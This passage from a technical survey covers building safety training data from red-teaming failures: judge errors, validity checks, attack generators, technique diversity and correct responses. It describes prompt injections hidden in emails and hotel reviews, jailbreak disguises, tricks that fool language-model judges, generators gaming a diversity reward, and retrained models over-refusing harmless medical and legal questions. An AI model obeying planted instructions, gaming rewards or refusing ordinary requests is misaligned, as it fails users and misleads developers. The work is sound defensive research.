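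The number of rounds explains only part of the disagreement between the studies. If the 2021 experiment by Wallace and colleagues had stopped after four rounds, it would have favoured ordinary data, as the one-round study by Kaushik and colleagues did on most outside datasets. But the fixed-model condition in Wallace and colleagues' experiment closely resembles Kaushik and colleagues' design, since workers in both attacked a model that never changed. That condition produced fewer usable examples, 7,102 compared with about 11,300, and still beat ordinary data.

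The test sets are a more likely explanation. Wallace and colleagues trained on about 700 examples per paragraph and tested on the same paragraphs. Kaushik and colleagues had about three questions per passage and tested on text from other sources. When the 2021 team also tried two outside test sets, all three kinds of training data gave about the same accuracy as the model they had started from. In Kaushik and colleagues' results, adversarial data often helped on DROP, an exception that fits this explanation because DROP's creators had also used a model to reject easy questions. The task may matter as well, but each team studied only one, so we can't separate its effect from that of the test set.

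A gain that appears only on adversarial tests is still worth having for a safety developer, because the training is meant to stop attackers. Losses on ordinary questions make the model less useful, but developers can reduce them by keeping ordinary data in the training mix. When Kaushik and colleagues added their adversarial questions to their original 23,100 examples, the resulting model matched one trained on ordinary data on more of the outside datasets.

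### Failures collected against another model

Attacks on an older model are often already available, so it would save money if they also helped train a newer one. Bartolo and colleagues tested whether they do, using three reading-comprehension programs of increasing strength, called BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. Workers wrote questions to defeat each program, and the team kept 10,000 per program for training. The tests again used an F1 score, which here measures how much the words in the program's answer overlap with those in the human one.

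After training on 10,000 ordinary questions, a copy of RoBERTa scored 22.1% on new questions that RoBERTa had answered incorrectly. It scored 41.0% when trained instead on questions collected against RoBERTa itself, and 39.9% when trained on questions collected against BiDAF, a much weaker model. The difference between the last two scores is within the normal variation between training runs, so the older BiDAF data was about as useful as the RoBERTa data. Wallace and colleagues found something similar in 2021 when they trained a newer model, ALBERT, on data collected with RoBERTa. Data collected with a model that was updated during collection still gave the best result, but its lead over data collected with a fixed model was smaller than before.

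BiDAF, the weaker program, gained much less. It scored only 11.6% on its own hard questions after training on similar ones, compared with 15.7% after training on ordinary questions. A model may be too limited to learn from its own failures.

Other failures disappeared without any training on them. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model on its original data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The original BERT and RoBERTa had answered none of their test questions exactly right, but the new copies got 18.9% and 16.1% right on average. A developer who trains a replacement from scratch could mistake this improvement for a benefit of the attack data. Bartolo and colleagues suggest having workers attack several copies of a model at once, so that the data depends less on the quirks of any one copy.

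Safety failures may transfer between models less well than errors in reading comprehension. Each developer decides what its model should refuse and trains it accordingly, so a jailbreak that works on one company's model may not work on another's.

### What the record keeps

A failure is useful for training only if someone can run it again and understand why it happened. For the invoice attack on the email assistant, a complete record would look like this:

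| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Context | The developer's instructions, the user's request, every message that the assistant read, the available tools and the settings for random sampling |
| Technique | An instruction hidden in a fake delivery notice |
| Goal | To send the latest invoice to an outside address |
| Response | Everything the assistant wrote and did, for each attempt, including the failed ones |
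| Model version | The exact weights, and any filters running around the model |
| Judgement | The verdict, the judge and its instructions, and any human label |

The context has to include the whole conversation, because some failures can't be recognised without it. In Dinan and colleagues' conversation task, many replies were offensive only as an answer to the previous speaker. Their best classifier had an F1 of 66.4% when it learnt from whole conversations and 59.0% when it saw only the final message.

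Technique is the hardest field to fill in consistently. *AutoPI* notes that researchers have no shared standard for deciding when two techniques differ. A catalogue such as the one in *SoK* at least gives everyone the same labels, though a single attack may need several. For example, what practitioners call a "strong arm attack" combines capital letters with either a claim to override earlier instructions or a false claim to be an insider. The catalogue also leaves out search methods, such as requesting new responses until the attack works. A record should keep these separate from the technique, because they describe how the attacker found the failure, not how the attack text works.

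The exact model version shows whether a failure is still current, and the response field needs all the attempts because one success in a single try and one success in 50 call for different treatment. The judgement field needs the verdict, the model used as the judge, and the wording of its instructions. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that how well a language-model judge withstands manipulation depends heavily on both the model and the wording. If the developer later finds a fault in a judge, they can use these records to find every verdict it could have affected.

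### How judge errors get into the training set

Suppose a developer makes 10,000 jailbreak attempts on a chatbot and 200 of them really succeed. The judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,800 attempts. It returns 180 real failures and 196 false ones, so more than half of the collection is wrong. The share of flagged attempts that are real is the judge's precision:

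$$\frac{T\alpha}{T\alpha + F(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is again the true attack success rate, and $T$ and $F$ are the judge's rates of correct and false flags. In the example, precision is 48%. With the same judge, it would have been 92% if 2,000 of the attempts had succeeded and 18% if only 50 had. A developer therefore collects more false failures for each real one as the target gets better at resisting attacks.

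The effect of training on a false failure depends on the response. Some flagged responses are refusals that describe the harm in question, and training the model to refuse these requests changes little except the wording. Others are safe, useful answers to requests that only sound dangerous, such as a question about which household cleaners not to mix. With 196 examples of this kind, the model would learn to refuse harmless questions alongside whatever it learns from the 180 real failures. If a generator is trained using the same judge, false successes also reward it for prompts that the judge wrongly scores as successes, even though they didn't work on the target.

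The 20 successful attacks that the judge missed can also affect training. If the developer reuses unflagged responses as examples of good behaviour, the model learns to repeat those harmful answers.

Judges used in practice often do worse than the one in this example. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares six judges on 100 prompts and responses that three experts had labelled, about half of them jailbreaks. One judge missed 74% of the jailbreaks. Another, which followed fixed rules, flagged 23% of the harmless responses. At that rate, the 9,800 unsuccessful attempts in the example would produce about 2,250 false failures.

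*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found that different types of judge fail in opposite ways. A purpose-built classifier caught 97.4% of harmful responses, with a precision of 83.5%. Three general language models used as judges had a precision of 81% to 94% but caught 6% to 65% of the harmful responses. A judge that catches 6% would find only 12 of the 200 real failures in the example.

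The language models were also easy to mislead. When Gao added harmless framing around a harmful response, each model changed its verdict in 57% to 100% of cases. Much of this effect came from a single sentence of refusal at the start, so a developer who relies on such a judge could miss a target's tendency to refuse first and then comply. The classifier changed its verdict in at most 6.7% of these cases, although an attack designed with access to its weights reversed 21 of 30 correct verdicts.

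*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides the largest set of human checks, covering 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People labelled 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless, which would mean that only 22% of the flags were right. The paper reverses the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but its description of the scores as rarer towards the harmful end agrees with the counts. The sample came from selected combinations of attack and model, so 22% is not an estimate of the judge's precision in ordinary use.

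The study then tested four other judges on the labelled responses and found them only slightly better than chance on average. The test was hard because one judge had already flagged every response, so most of the easy cases, in which a model plainly refuses, were gone. But a developer who uses a second judge to check a set of flagged failures faces a similar situation.

Sampling thousands of responses to one request tends to accumulate false flags by chance, because the judge has more opportunities to make a mistake. An attack that uses the judge's score to improve itself can exploit these mistakes more directly, by finding text that raises the score without making the response more harmful.

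The simplest correction is to have people review the flagged attempts, which in the example means reading 376 responses instead of 10,000. Adding a second judge with the same error rates would be cheaper than human review. If the two judges made their mistakes independently, requiring both to agree would leave 162 real failures and about four false ones. In practice, judges tend to make mistakes on the same responses, so the gain would be smaller. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged responses for each harmful request before treating that request as broken.

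Misses are harder to find because the 20 missed successes are spread over 9,624 unflagged attempts. A reviewer who read 500 of these at random would expect to find about one. Gao recommends reporting both precision and recall on a set of human-labelled cases. To measure recall with a reasonable amount of work, that set needs far more real successes than a random sample would contain.

### Checking that a failure is valid

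A failure can be unsuitable for training even when the judge is right that the attacker's goal came about. One reason is that the attack may have used powers no real attacker has. In the work of He and colleagues, the attacker can add text to the emails, web pages and other outside material that an agent reads, but can't alter the developer's instructions, the user's request, the agent's earlier actions, its weights or the environment it works in. If a generator succeeded by changing the user's request, training on the result would prepare the email assistant for something that the sender of an email can't do. A program can check this by comparing the attacked mailbox with the clean one and confirming that the injected text is the only difference.

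The original material also has to stay in place. If the attack text replaces the messages that the user wanted summarised, the assistant can't finish the summary, and the developer has no correct response to train towards. The developer should also run the task without the attack. If the assistant still forwards the invoice, perhaps because the user had asked it to send all invoices to an accountant, the injection did not cause the failure.

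People who search for inputs on which a model's answer differs from theirs find real errors, but they also find questions with no single right answer and cases in which they are wrong themselves. In the 2021 experiment by Wallace and colleagues, three other workers labelled each statement without seeing the original label. The team kept the statement if all three agreed. Otherwise, two more workers labelled it, and the team kept it only if four of the five agreed. Workers could also mark a statement as spam or badly written. This process removed 30% of the ordinary statements, 35% of those written against the fixed model and 37% of those written against the updated one.

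Bartolo and colleagues found that questions written against stronger models were more often ambiguous. They counted a question as answerable if at least one of three other people gave the same answer as the person who wrote it. About 88% of the questions written against BiDAF passed, compared with 85% for BERT and 83% for RoBERTa. The check can also remove valid questions that are just hard. The team removed individual failed questions only from the validation and test data, so the training sets probably still contained some unanswerable questions.

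Checking every example is expensive, so some teams check only a sample. Kaushik and colleagues had about 20% of their questions checked, and they discarded everything from a worker if at least a fifth of that worker's checked questions were wrong. A few questions that broke the instructions still got through, including some about the numbers printed in a passage instead of its meaning.

The ambiguous cases in safety data are often requests that reasonable reviewers disagree about, such as a question about how a common scam works. A written rule settles them in advance. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted everything from 3 (a partial answer with significant warnings) upwards as harmful. They also counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply but gave instructions that wouldn't work. Rando and colleagues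 object to counting harmless content as a successful attack, and they have a good case when the goal is to measure danger. The looser rule is easier to defend for training, because a developer wants the model to decline such requests even when it would have answered them badly.

### Keeping prompts that drew unsafe and helpful replies

One way to reduce false failures automatically is to count a reply as a failure only if it is useful as well as unsafe. Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, applied this rule to four language models with one to two billion parameters. They first removed the models' existing safety training to measure the effect of their own method. In each of 15 rounds, one helper model expanded a sample of harmful prompts and another disguised their intent. The target model gave several replies to each disguised prompt. One automatic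 judge scored each reply for safety, with higher scores for safer replies, and another scored it for helpfulness.

The team kept a prompt if at least one reply $i$ met both conditions:

$$s_i < 0.58 \quad\text{and}\quad h_i > 0.2$$

where $s_i$ is the safety score and $h_i$ the helpfulness score. The same reply has to pass both tests, so a prompt with one unsafe but useless reply and one helpful but safe reply doesn't count. The rule should remove many of the refusals and garbled replies that a safety judge flags by mistake. It is less effective against safe, useful answers that the judge wrongly considers unsafe, because these pass the helpfulness test easily. They are also the false failures most likely to cause over-refusal. And because a single reply is enough, drawing more replies gives the judges more opportunities to be wrong.

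The team retrains the two helper models on the prompts that pass, and these models then write the next attacks. The target learns from pairs of better and worse replies, which the team chooses by a separate rule based on differences in their scores. A prompt can therefore improve the helper models without entering the target's training set.

On collections of harmful prompts, the retrained targets scored 41.2% better on safety than the versions without safety training, but their helpfulness fell by 9.4%. They were also 17.1% safer than models trained on a much larger human-labelled dataset. These tests used different automatic judges from those that selected the data. When people rated the replies, the safety advantage over the models trained on human labels was 7.94%. The main results compare complete pipelines, so they don't show how much the selection rule contributed. Saha and colleagues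 also caution that results may differ for models that still have their original safety training, which is where most developers would start.

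## Choosing attacks by technique rather than by number

Successful attacks can still make a poor training set if most of them use the same technique. He et al. tested whether the generator that finds more successful attacks also supplies better training data. They ran the generators RL-Hammer and PISmith on the same 560 simulated tasks for 250 training steps each, then retrained one copy of the target model on each generator's successful injections. They did this for two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, using both RL and SFT.

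### More attacks without more resistance

| Target model | Generator | Training tasks broken | Injections collected | Worst ASR after RL | Worst ASR after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |

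The worst ASR is the highest ASR across three attacks that neither generator had used: a fixed attack that imitates the formatting of a conversation, and the two rewriting searches described earlier. PISmith successfully attacked more training tasks and supplied more injections for both models, but training on its data produced the less resistant model in every comparison except SFT on Qwen3-4B, one of four, where PISmith's larger set did slightly better.

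Each rate comes from only 40 test tasks. In the most striking comparison, RL on Qwen3-4B, the attackers broke 19 tasks after training on the larger set and 11 after training on the smaller one. A rough calculation that treats the two results as independent samples gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.475 \times 0.525}{40} + \frac{0.275 \times 0.725}{40}} \approx 0.106$$

so a 95% interval for the 20-point difference runs from about −1 to 41 points. Both models faced the same 40 tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be more precise. In the other three comparisons the difference is one or two tasks. These results give no support to the idea that more attacks produce more resistance, but they are too uncertain to show that the larger set did harm.

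The 40 tasks are also unusually hard. The two searches were too expensive to run on all 420 test tasks, so He and colleagues chose the 40 from those on which fixed attacks had already broken the original Qwen3-4B. The rates would probably be lower on an ordinary sample.

The two training sets also differ in more than their techniques. At each step, RL-Hammer generated 32 candidate injections for each of four tasks and PISmith generated 16 per task, for totals of 32,000 and 16,000 over the whole run. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith's successful injections covered 385 tasks and RL-Hammer's covered 187. Any of these differences could affect what the target learns, and He and colleagues say they have not shown that poor coverage of techniques is the only cause.

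### Why generators repeat themselves

Mode collapse follows from what the generator's training rewards. Suppose a generator knows two techniques, which break 50% and 45% of tasks, and uses the first with probability $q$. Its expected reward per attack is

$$0.50\,q + 0.45\,(1-q) = 0.45 + 0.05\,q$$

This is highest at $q = 1$, so training pushes the generator to drop the second technique, even though it works almost as well and the developer needs examples of both. A technique that the generator has never tried earns no reward, so training does not encourage it.

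RL-Hammer and PISmith both include measures against repetition. PISmith gives the generator a bonus for less predictable word choices but shrinks the bonus when the average success rate passes a threshold, so the generator explores less once it has a technique that works. RL-Hammer can reward differences between injections, measured by counting shared sequences of words or by comparing *embeddings*, vectors that represent the meaning of a text. According to He and colleagues, RL-Hammer's developers found that the generator earned this reward by changing capitalization and wording, or by putting irrelevant text in front of the same attack.

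Comparing whole texts fails because most of an injection's words have nothing to do with its technique. For example, two messages to the email assistant may both claim that the user's task is finished, but one then asks for an invoice and the other for a bank transfer. If they share few words, a text comparison will count them as different attacks. Replacing names and account numbers with placeholders, as *AutoPI* does, partly solves this, but differences between irrelevant sentences would still count as variety.

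*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) reports the same failure with jailbreak-style requests. Two generators scored well on embedding distance, but most of their prompts fell into a single category of harm. One repeatedly produced requests about finding out where a particular person lives.

A generator's attacks can seem more or less diverse depending on the measure used. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) scores the diversity of attacks and of attack styles separately, and one generator of prompt injections scored 0.21 on the first and 0.56 on the second. The paper also prints sample attacks for readers to compare, because diversity is hard to measure.

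Success and diversity don't always conflict. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the RL-trained generators that were more successful also tended to produce more diverse attacks, although successful attacks from an untrained model, Qwen3-8B, were slightly more diverse than those from the best trained generators. Adding a reward for diversity improved both success and diversity in some runs, but it made training less stable, and other runs produced very poor generators.

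### Building a dictionary of techniques

He and colleagues try to reward new techniques directly. Their method adapts *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to break jailbreak prompts down into recurring techniques. He and colleagues cite it as evidence that resistance to unseen jailbreaks depends on the variety of the training attacks as well as their number.

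The method first passes each successful injection to a small language model, which writes one or more records. Each record contains a short name for a technique, the words in the injection that carry it out, and an explanation of how those words redirect the agent. The explanation leaves out the task. For example, if the task involves invoices and the injection falsely claims that the user's request is complete, the explanation would describe the false claim but not mention invoices. An injection that combines two techniques should produce two records.

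Thousands of injections produce thousands of overlapping explanations. To find what they have in common, the method converts each explanation into an embedding and applies *sparse dictionary learning*, which looks for a small set of vectors that can be combined to rebuild all the others. It solves

$$\min_{B,\,C} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - BC \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert C \rVert_1 \quad \text{with every column of } B \text{ at most length } 1$$

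Each column of $X$ is the embedding of one explanation. Each of the 32 columns of the dictionary $B$ represents a recurring component of the attacks, and $C$ contains the amount of each component in each explanation. The first term is the sum of squared errors in rebuilding $X$. The second term is the sum of the absolute values in $C$, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, and it pushes most entries of $C$ to zero. Each explanation then uses only a few components, which makes the components easier to interpret as techniques.

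A column of $B$ is a list of numbers. To describe it in words, the method finds the few original explanations that best reconstruct the column, and a language model uses them to write a name and description. The method then merges components with nearly identical descriptions.

The developer can now measure how much of a new injection the dictionary already explains. The method extracts the injection's records, finds the five components that contribute most to rebuilding each one, and gives their descriptions to a second language model. This model lists the parts of the new technique and rates from 1 to 5 how completely the known components cover them. It gives critical parts twice the weight of minor ones and subtracts a point if any critical part is missing. The method then rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averages them over the injection's records. An injection with one familiar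 technique and one new one would score about 0.5.

The result is the *explainability score*, $E$, and the generator's extra reward is

$$r_{\text{cov}} = V(1 - E)$$

where $V$ is 1 if the injection succeeds and 0 if it fails. Without $V$, the generator could earn the reward by writing nonsense that no known technique explains.

The method uses the earlier formula for $A$ to compare rewards within each group of six candidates for the same task, and it gives the coverage reward half the weight of the success reward. Suppose three of the six succeed, two with a familiar technique and one with a completely new one. Ignoring a small reward for correct formatting, the new attack gets a combined value of about 2.1, each familiar success about 0.8 and each failure about −1.2. Training therefore makes both techniques more likely, but it reinforces the new one much more strongly.

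The dictionary also has to change during the run. If it stayed fixed, the generator could find one technique outside it and repeat that. If it covered only recent attacks, the generator could return to its earlier techniques. He and colleagues therefore rebuild the dictionary every 25 steps, keeping the old records and adding new ones only from attacks that scored below 0.5.

### Testing the coverage reward

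To compare the three generators, He and colleagues sorted each one's successful injections in the order it found them. After every 25 steps, they built a dictionary from all the injections found so far and measured how well it explained attacks from the unseen program that imitates conversation formatting. If a generator keeps finding relevant techniques, this measure should keep rising.

RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's stayed flat or drifted down after the first 50 steps. With the coverage reward, the new generator eventually reached about 0.60 and 0.77 on the same two models, respectively.

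A downward drift in the score can't mean that PISmith lost techniques, because its collection only grew. He and colleagues suggest that repeated attacks came to dominate the reconstruction error, so the dictionary used its few components to represent them. The score therefore depends on how common a technique is as well as on whether it appears at all. This may be useful for training data, since a model will learn little from a technique that appears twice in 7,000 examples.

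The curves also partly test whether the generator learnt to do what it was rewarded for, because the same extraction and grading produce both the coverage reward and the curves. No one has checked the grader against human judgements. The unseen attacks come from a single program, so a score of 0.77 is weak evidence of how much of the full range of techniques the collection covers.

Resistance after retraining is more independent evidence. Here are the same four comparisons with the new generator added, as tasks broken out of 40 under the worst of the three attacks:

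| Target and training | RL-Hammer data | PISmith data | New generator's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The new data gave the best result in all four comparisons, with three to six fewer broken tasks than the better of the other two sets. This consistency is encouraging, but the comparisons aren't independent because they use the same test tasks.

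The new generator also successfully attacked the most training tasks, 70.54% on Qwen3-4B and 41.07% on Llama-3.1-8B, and collected the most injections, 8,299 and 2,112. The table is therefore also consistent with the view that the number of attacks is what matters. At each step the new generator attacked 12 tasks with six candidates each, so over the run it had three times as many chances as PISmith to attack a given task, with only slightly more candidates in total. The team also first fine-tuned it on some simple attacks from AgentDojo, the benchmark that supplies the test tasks. They excluded those attacks from the test, but the fine-tuning may have given the generator a more varied start.

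He et al. did not test the effect of the coverage reward separately. That would require running the same generator with only that reward switched off, then training on samples of equal size from the two collections. Their ablation, which removes parts of the method one at a time, covers only the training of the agent. The gain therefore comes from the new generator as a whole, and how much of it is due to the coverage reward is unknown.

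### Variety with the number of attacks held constant

*TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating the variety of attacks from their number. It disguised one set of harmful requests in three ways. The first version used only a technique that rewrites requests in the past tense, the second used only ReNeLLM, which paraphrases and restructures requests, and the third mixed six methods, including those two. *TRIDENT* then fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on each version, paired with safe responses. The three training sets share the same requests, so the number of examples should not explain the results.

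The table gives attack success rates, counting only the replies that an automatic judge placed at the top of a five-point scale of harm.

| Test set | Before training | Past tense only | ReNeLLM only | Mix of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 19% | 8% | 7% | 2% |
| XSTest, rewritten in the past tense | 41% | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| AdvBench, disguised with personas | 44% | 49% | 36% | 9% |
| SC-Safety (Chinese) | 35% | 23% | 8% | 8% |
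| StrongReject | 25% | 17% | 18% | 9% |
| DAN | 49% | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| JailbreakV | 45% | 28% | 24% | 19% |

The mix did best or tied for best on every test. Training on past-tense rewriting alone gave no protection against the persona attacks, and their success rate rose slightly. The mix cut that rate to 9%, but persona disguises are one of its six methods, so the drop is mostly resistance to a familiar technique. On DAN and JailbreakV, two jailbreak collections from other researchers, the mix beat the better single method by only five or six points.

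On the past-tense test, the model trained only on past-tense rewriting failed four times as often as the model trained on the mix, even though it should have done best there. A likely reason is how the attacks were selected. Wu and colleagues included a disguised request in the mixed set only if it had succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B, and they describe no such filter for the other two sets. Part of the mix's advantage may therefore come from choosing attacks that work.

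The same study also shows that varied wording has some value in itself. From a collection of plain harmful requests, Wu and colleagues made three training sets of 3,000 requests each. The first was a random sample, the second contained requests that a language model had rewritten in simpler vocabulary while keeping their intent, and the third contained the requests most similar to one another. After training, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 14% for the random sample, 27% for the simplified set and 23% for the similar set. The random sample gave the lowest rate on all seven tests. A developer who removes every rewording of a technique may therefore lose some of the benefit of training, even though counting rewordings is a poor way to judge coverage.

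*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related result on using varied responses to harmful prompts as training examples of what not to say. Jailbreaks succeeded 75% of the time before training and 36% after training on randomly sampled harmful responses. A search for variety mostly made small surface changes to the responses, and training on its results did no better than training on the random sample, lowering the success rate to 41%.

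### Retraining the target during the search

Another way to stop a generator repeating itself is to make its old attacks fail. OpenAI varied the target models when it trained GPT-Red, and Yun and colleagues change a single target during the search. Their generator attacks the target for a fixed number of steps, and a classifier decides which replies are harmful. The team then tells the target to refuse each successful prompt and fine-tunes it on those refusals. When the search resumes, prompts like the old ones earn little reward.

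At the same point, the team resets the generator to its original weights, because a generator that has specialised in one kind of attack may be slow to produce other kinds. The team pools the successful prompts from every round. The variety of prompts rose with each round and levelled off after about five rounds. The extra fine-tuning added 78 minutes to a search of about 22.5 hours.

The underlying generator uses a *GFlowNet*, a training method that already aims for variety. Instead of maximising the reward, it tries to produce each prompt $x$ with a probability proportional to

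$$p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability that an ordinary language model would write the prompt, $r(x)$ is the expected harmfulness of the reply, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the reward counts. A generator that did this perfectly would use every kind of successful prompt. In practice it learns only from prompts it has tried, and Yun and colleagues found that it stayed with the kinds that were easy to find.

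For the main test, they collected the same number of prompts, 1,024, with each method. They fine-tuned a fresh target on refusals to each set of prompts, then attacked each target with the generators from all the methods. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over four small open models. The columns are the attacking generators: one that only maximises reward, one that gets an extra reward for novelty, the GFlowNet, and the GFlowNet with periodic retraining of the target.

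| Source of the training prompts | Reward only | With novelty reward | GFlowNet | GFlowNet with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 92.2% | 81.5% | 96.6% | 88.8% |
| Reward only | 0.0% | 17.0% | 37.2% | 55.0% |
| With novelty reward | 13.4% | 0.0% | 39.2% | 48.5% |
| GFlowNet | 6.6% | 16.4% | 2.1% | 28.1% |
| GFlowNet with retraining | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Each model resists almost all attacks from the generator that produced its training set, so a developer who tested only on those attacks would rank the four sets as nearly equal. The other columns show larger differences. The model trained on reward-only prompts still fails on more than half of the attacks from the last generator, while the model trained on that generator's prompts resists attacks from all four generators.

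The last generator's attacks succeeded less often against untrained targets than the plain GFlowNet's (88.8% compared with 96.6%), but they made much better training data. This agrees with the comparison of PISmith and RL-Hammer, and here the size of the training set can't explain the difference.

Yun and colleagues summarise their result as a gain of more than 400 times, but their table is much more informative. They divided 31.28%, the new generator's success rate against a target trained on GFlowNet prompts, by 0.07%, GFlowNet's success rate against a target trained on the new generator's prompts. Both rates come from one target model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The 0.07% is about one success in 1,400 attempts, so a few more or fewer successes would change the ratio greatly. The 31.28% has a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points over three runs.

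The variety here is mainly in the kind of harm. Yun and colleagues measure it by sorting prompts into 11 categories of harm and giving each pair a distance of 0 if the categories match and 1 if they don't. The average distance is the chance that two random prompts belong to different categories,

$$1 - \sum_c p_c^2$$

where $p_c$ is the share of prompts in category $c$. A generator could score well by asking plainly for many kinds of harmful help, without any disguise. Coverage of this sort matters too. When Wu and colleagues trained a model on only two of 14 categories of harm, it did somewhat better in those two than a model trained on all 14, but worse in the others. Neither result shows that a model would resist a new technique.

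Retraining the target has a practical advantage over the dictionary, because nobody has to define a technique or trust a grader to recognise one. But whether it works depends on what the target learns in each round. If the target learns to refuse only particular phrases, the generator can keep using the same attack with new wording. The old attacks would also fail if the target learned to refuse too much.

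There are signs that this happened. Yun and colleagues' sample attacks include one question about the usual treatment for tetanus and another about the laws against assault in Spain. The classifier marked both as harmful, and the method pairs every prompt it collects with a refusal. The retrained Qwen model kept its scores on six general tests of knowledge and reasoning, but none of these measures over-refusal, so we can't tell how much of its near-perfect resistance comes from having learnt to refuse ordinary questions about medicine and law.

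## Turning attacks into training examples

Yun and colleagues paired every successful prompt with a refusal, which is the quickest way to turn an attack into a training example. This works only if the model should refuse all of those prompts, so a developer who has confirmed a failure has to decide what the model should have done. The developer then makes variants of the attack and adds benign counterparts.

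### The correct response

When a jailbreak asks only for harmful help, the model should refuse, but the quality of the refusal matters. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes WildJailbreak, a large public training set whose refusals came from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The team told GPT-3.5 to be as helpful as it could while refusing, for example by warning the user or suggesting another way to reach the same goal. They also removed the existing refusals from Tulu2Mix, the general training data they started from, because some of its answers started with a refusal and then gave the requested help anyway, and a model can't learn to refuse consistently from such answers.

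Other jailbreaks put a harmful request inside a legitimate one. Suppose a user writing a heist novel asks for a scene in which a thief opens a particular model of safe, with every step accurate enough to follow. A safe partial answer would include the scene but leave out the working method. If the developer pairs this prompt with a flat refusal in the training data, the model may learn to refuse requests for crime fiction.

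With an indirect prompt injection, as in the invoice example, the assistant should ignore the planted text and finish the user's task. Suppose a user asks for a comparison of three hotels based on their reviews, and one review of the Seaview contains an instruction for AI systems to rank the Seaview first. A developer who treats this like a jailbreak would train the assistant to refuse the comparison. The ASR would fall to zero because the Seaview would never come first, but any hotel could then block a comparison by planting a similar instruction in a rival's reviews.

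Developers can make subtler mistakes too. If the training answer leaves out the whole review, the assistant learns to discard the guest's complaint about noise along with the injected line. If the developer trains it to disregard anything phrased as an instruction, it will ignore a guest who advises asking for a room at the back, which is useful advice for the user. The developer also has to decide whether the assistant should tell the user about the planted line. An answer saved from a run without the attack won't mention the line, so training on it teaches the assistant not to warn the user.

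### Making variants of an attack

One failure can supply many training examples if the developer changes part of it and keeps the rest.

| Operation | What varies | What stays fixed | What it could help the model resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Words and sentence structure | Technique, goal and setting | New phrasings of the same attack |
| Translation | Language or encoding | Technique, goal and setting | The same attack in other languages or encodings |
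| Changing the goal | What the attacker wants | Technique and setting | The same technique used for other kinds of harm |
| Combining techniques | The number and mix of techniques | Goal and setting | New combinations of known techniques |
| Moving to another setting | The task, the tools and the material the model reads | Technique and, where possible, the goal | The same technique in other products |

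Each operation can also make the paired response wrong. For example, rewording can remove the detail that made a request harmful. A model should refuse a question about getting into a neighbour's locked flat, but a paraphrase that omits the neighbour is a question any locked-out tenant might ask. If the developer pairs the original refusal with the paraphrase, the model learns to refuse a harmless question.

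Translation can lose the same kind of detail, and a reviewer who doesn't read the language won't notice. The response needs translating as well, since a model trained on French attacks with English refusals may start answering French speakers in English. The training set also needs harmless French requests, or the model may treat French as a sign of an attack.

When the developer changes the goal of a jailbreak, the correct response may change too. The model should refuse if a role-play is used to request a weapon, but if the request is changed to the safe dose of a common painkiller, a careful answer may be correct. Changing the goal of an injection doesn't change the correct response unless the new goal happens to match something the user asked for. The hotel assistant should finish the comparison whether the planted line is meant to get a better ranking or the user's address.

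Combining techniques can obscure the original request. The WildTeaming project studied such combinations, starting with jailbreaks written by real users. The team read about 200 of these prompts from public chat logs and identified 35 techniques. GPT-4 then labelled the techniques in 16,854 prompts, and the team grouped the 105,438 labels into 5,688 clusters by similarity of definition. The team built training data by having GPT-4 and another language model, Mixtral, rewrite each harmful request using two to seven techniques from the 500 most common clusters.

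Combining more techniques did not always make a better attack. The team measured how often it could find a target number of distinct successful attacks on the same request within 30 tries, then averaged the results for targets of one to five. Against Vicuna-7B, an open model, this average was 65.4% with one random technique per attack, 80.5% with four and 79.0% with six. The test used only 41 requests, so the last two figures are effectively equal.

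Combining tactics can produce a prompt that no longer fits its label, as one of the paper's sample attacks shows. The original request asked for a script that damages a computer's hard drive. The rewritten prompt asks for a story about mischievous creatures that play pranks inside a computer, and a harmless story would satisfy it. WildJailbreak pairs each disguised request with the refusal written for the original, so examples like this one would teach the model to refuse stories.

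To catch such cases, the team ran every rewrite through two classifiers, one for prompts that had drifted off topic and one for prompts that no longer carried much risk. GPT-4 supplied most of the training labels for the risk classifier, judging each prompt four times under different instructions. The team kept a label only when all four judgements agreed.

Moving an attack to another setting can change which instructions the model should follow. An assistant should not follow instructions in a hotel review, but a programmer may ask a coding agent to follow the set-up instructions in a project's documentation. If the developer moves an injection into the documentation and keeps the rule that the agent should ignore all instructions it finds there, the agent can't do the set-up. The developer also has to record a new answer, because the one saved from the old setting no longer fits.

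### Expanding a few observed jailbreaks

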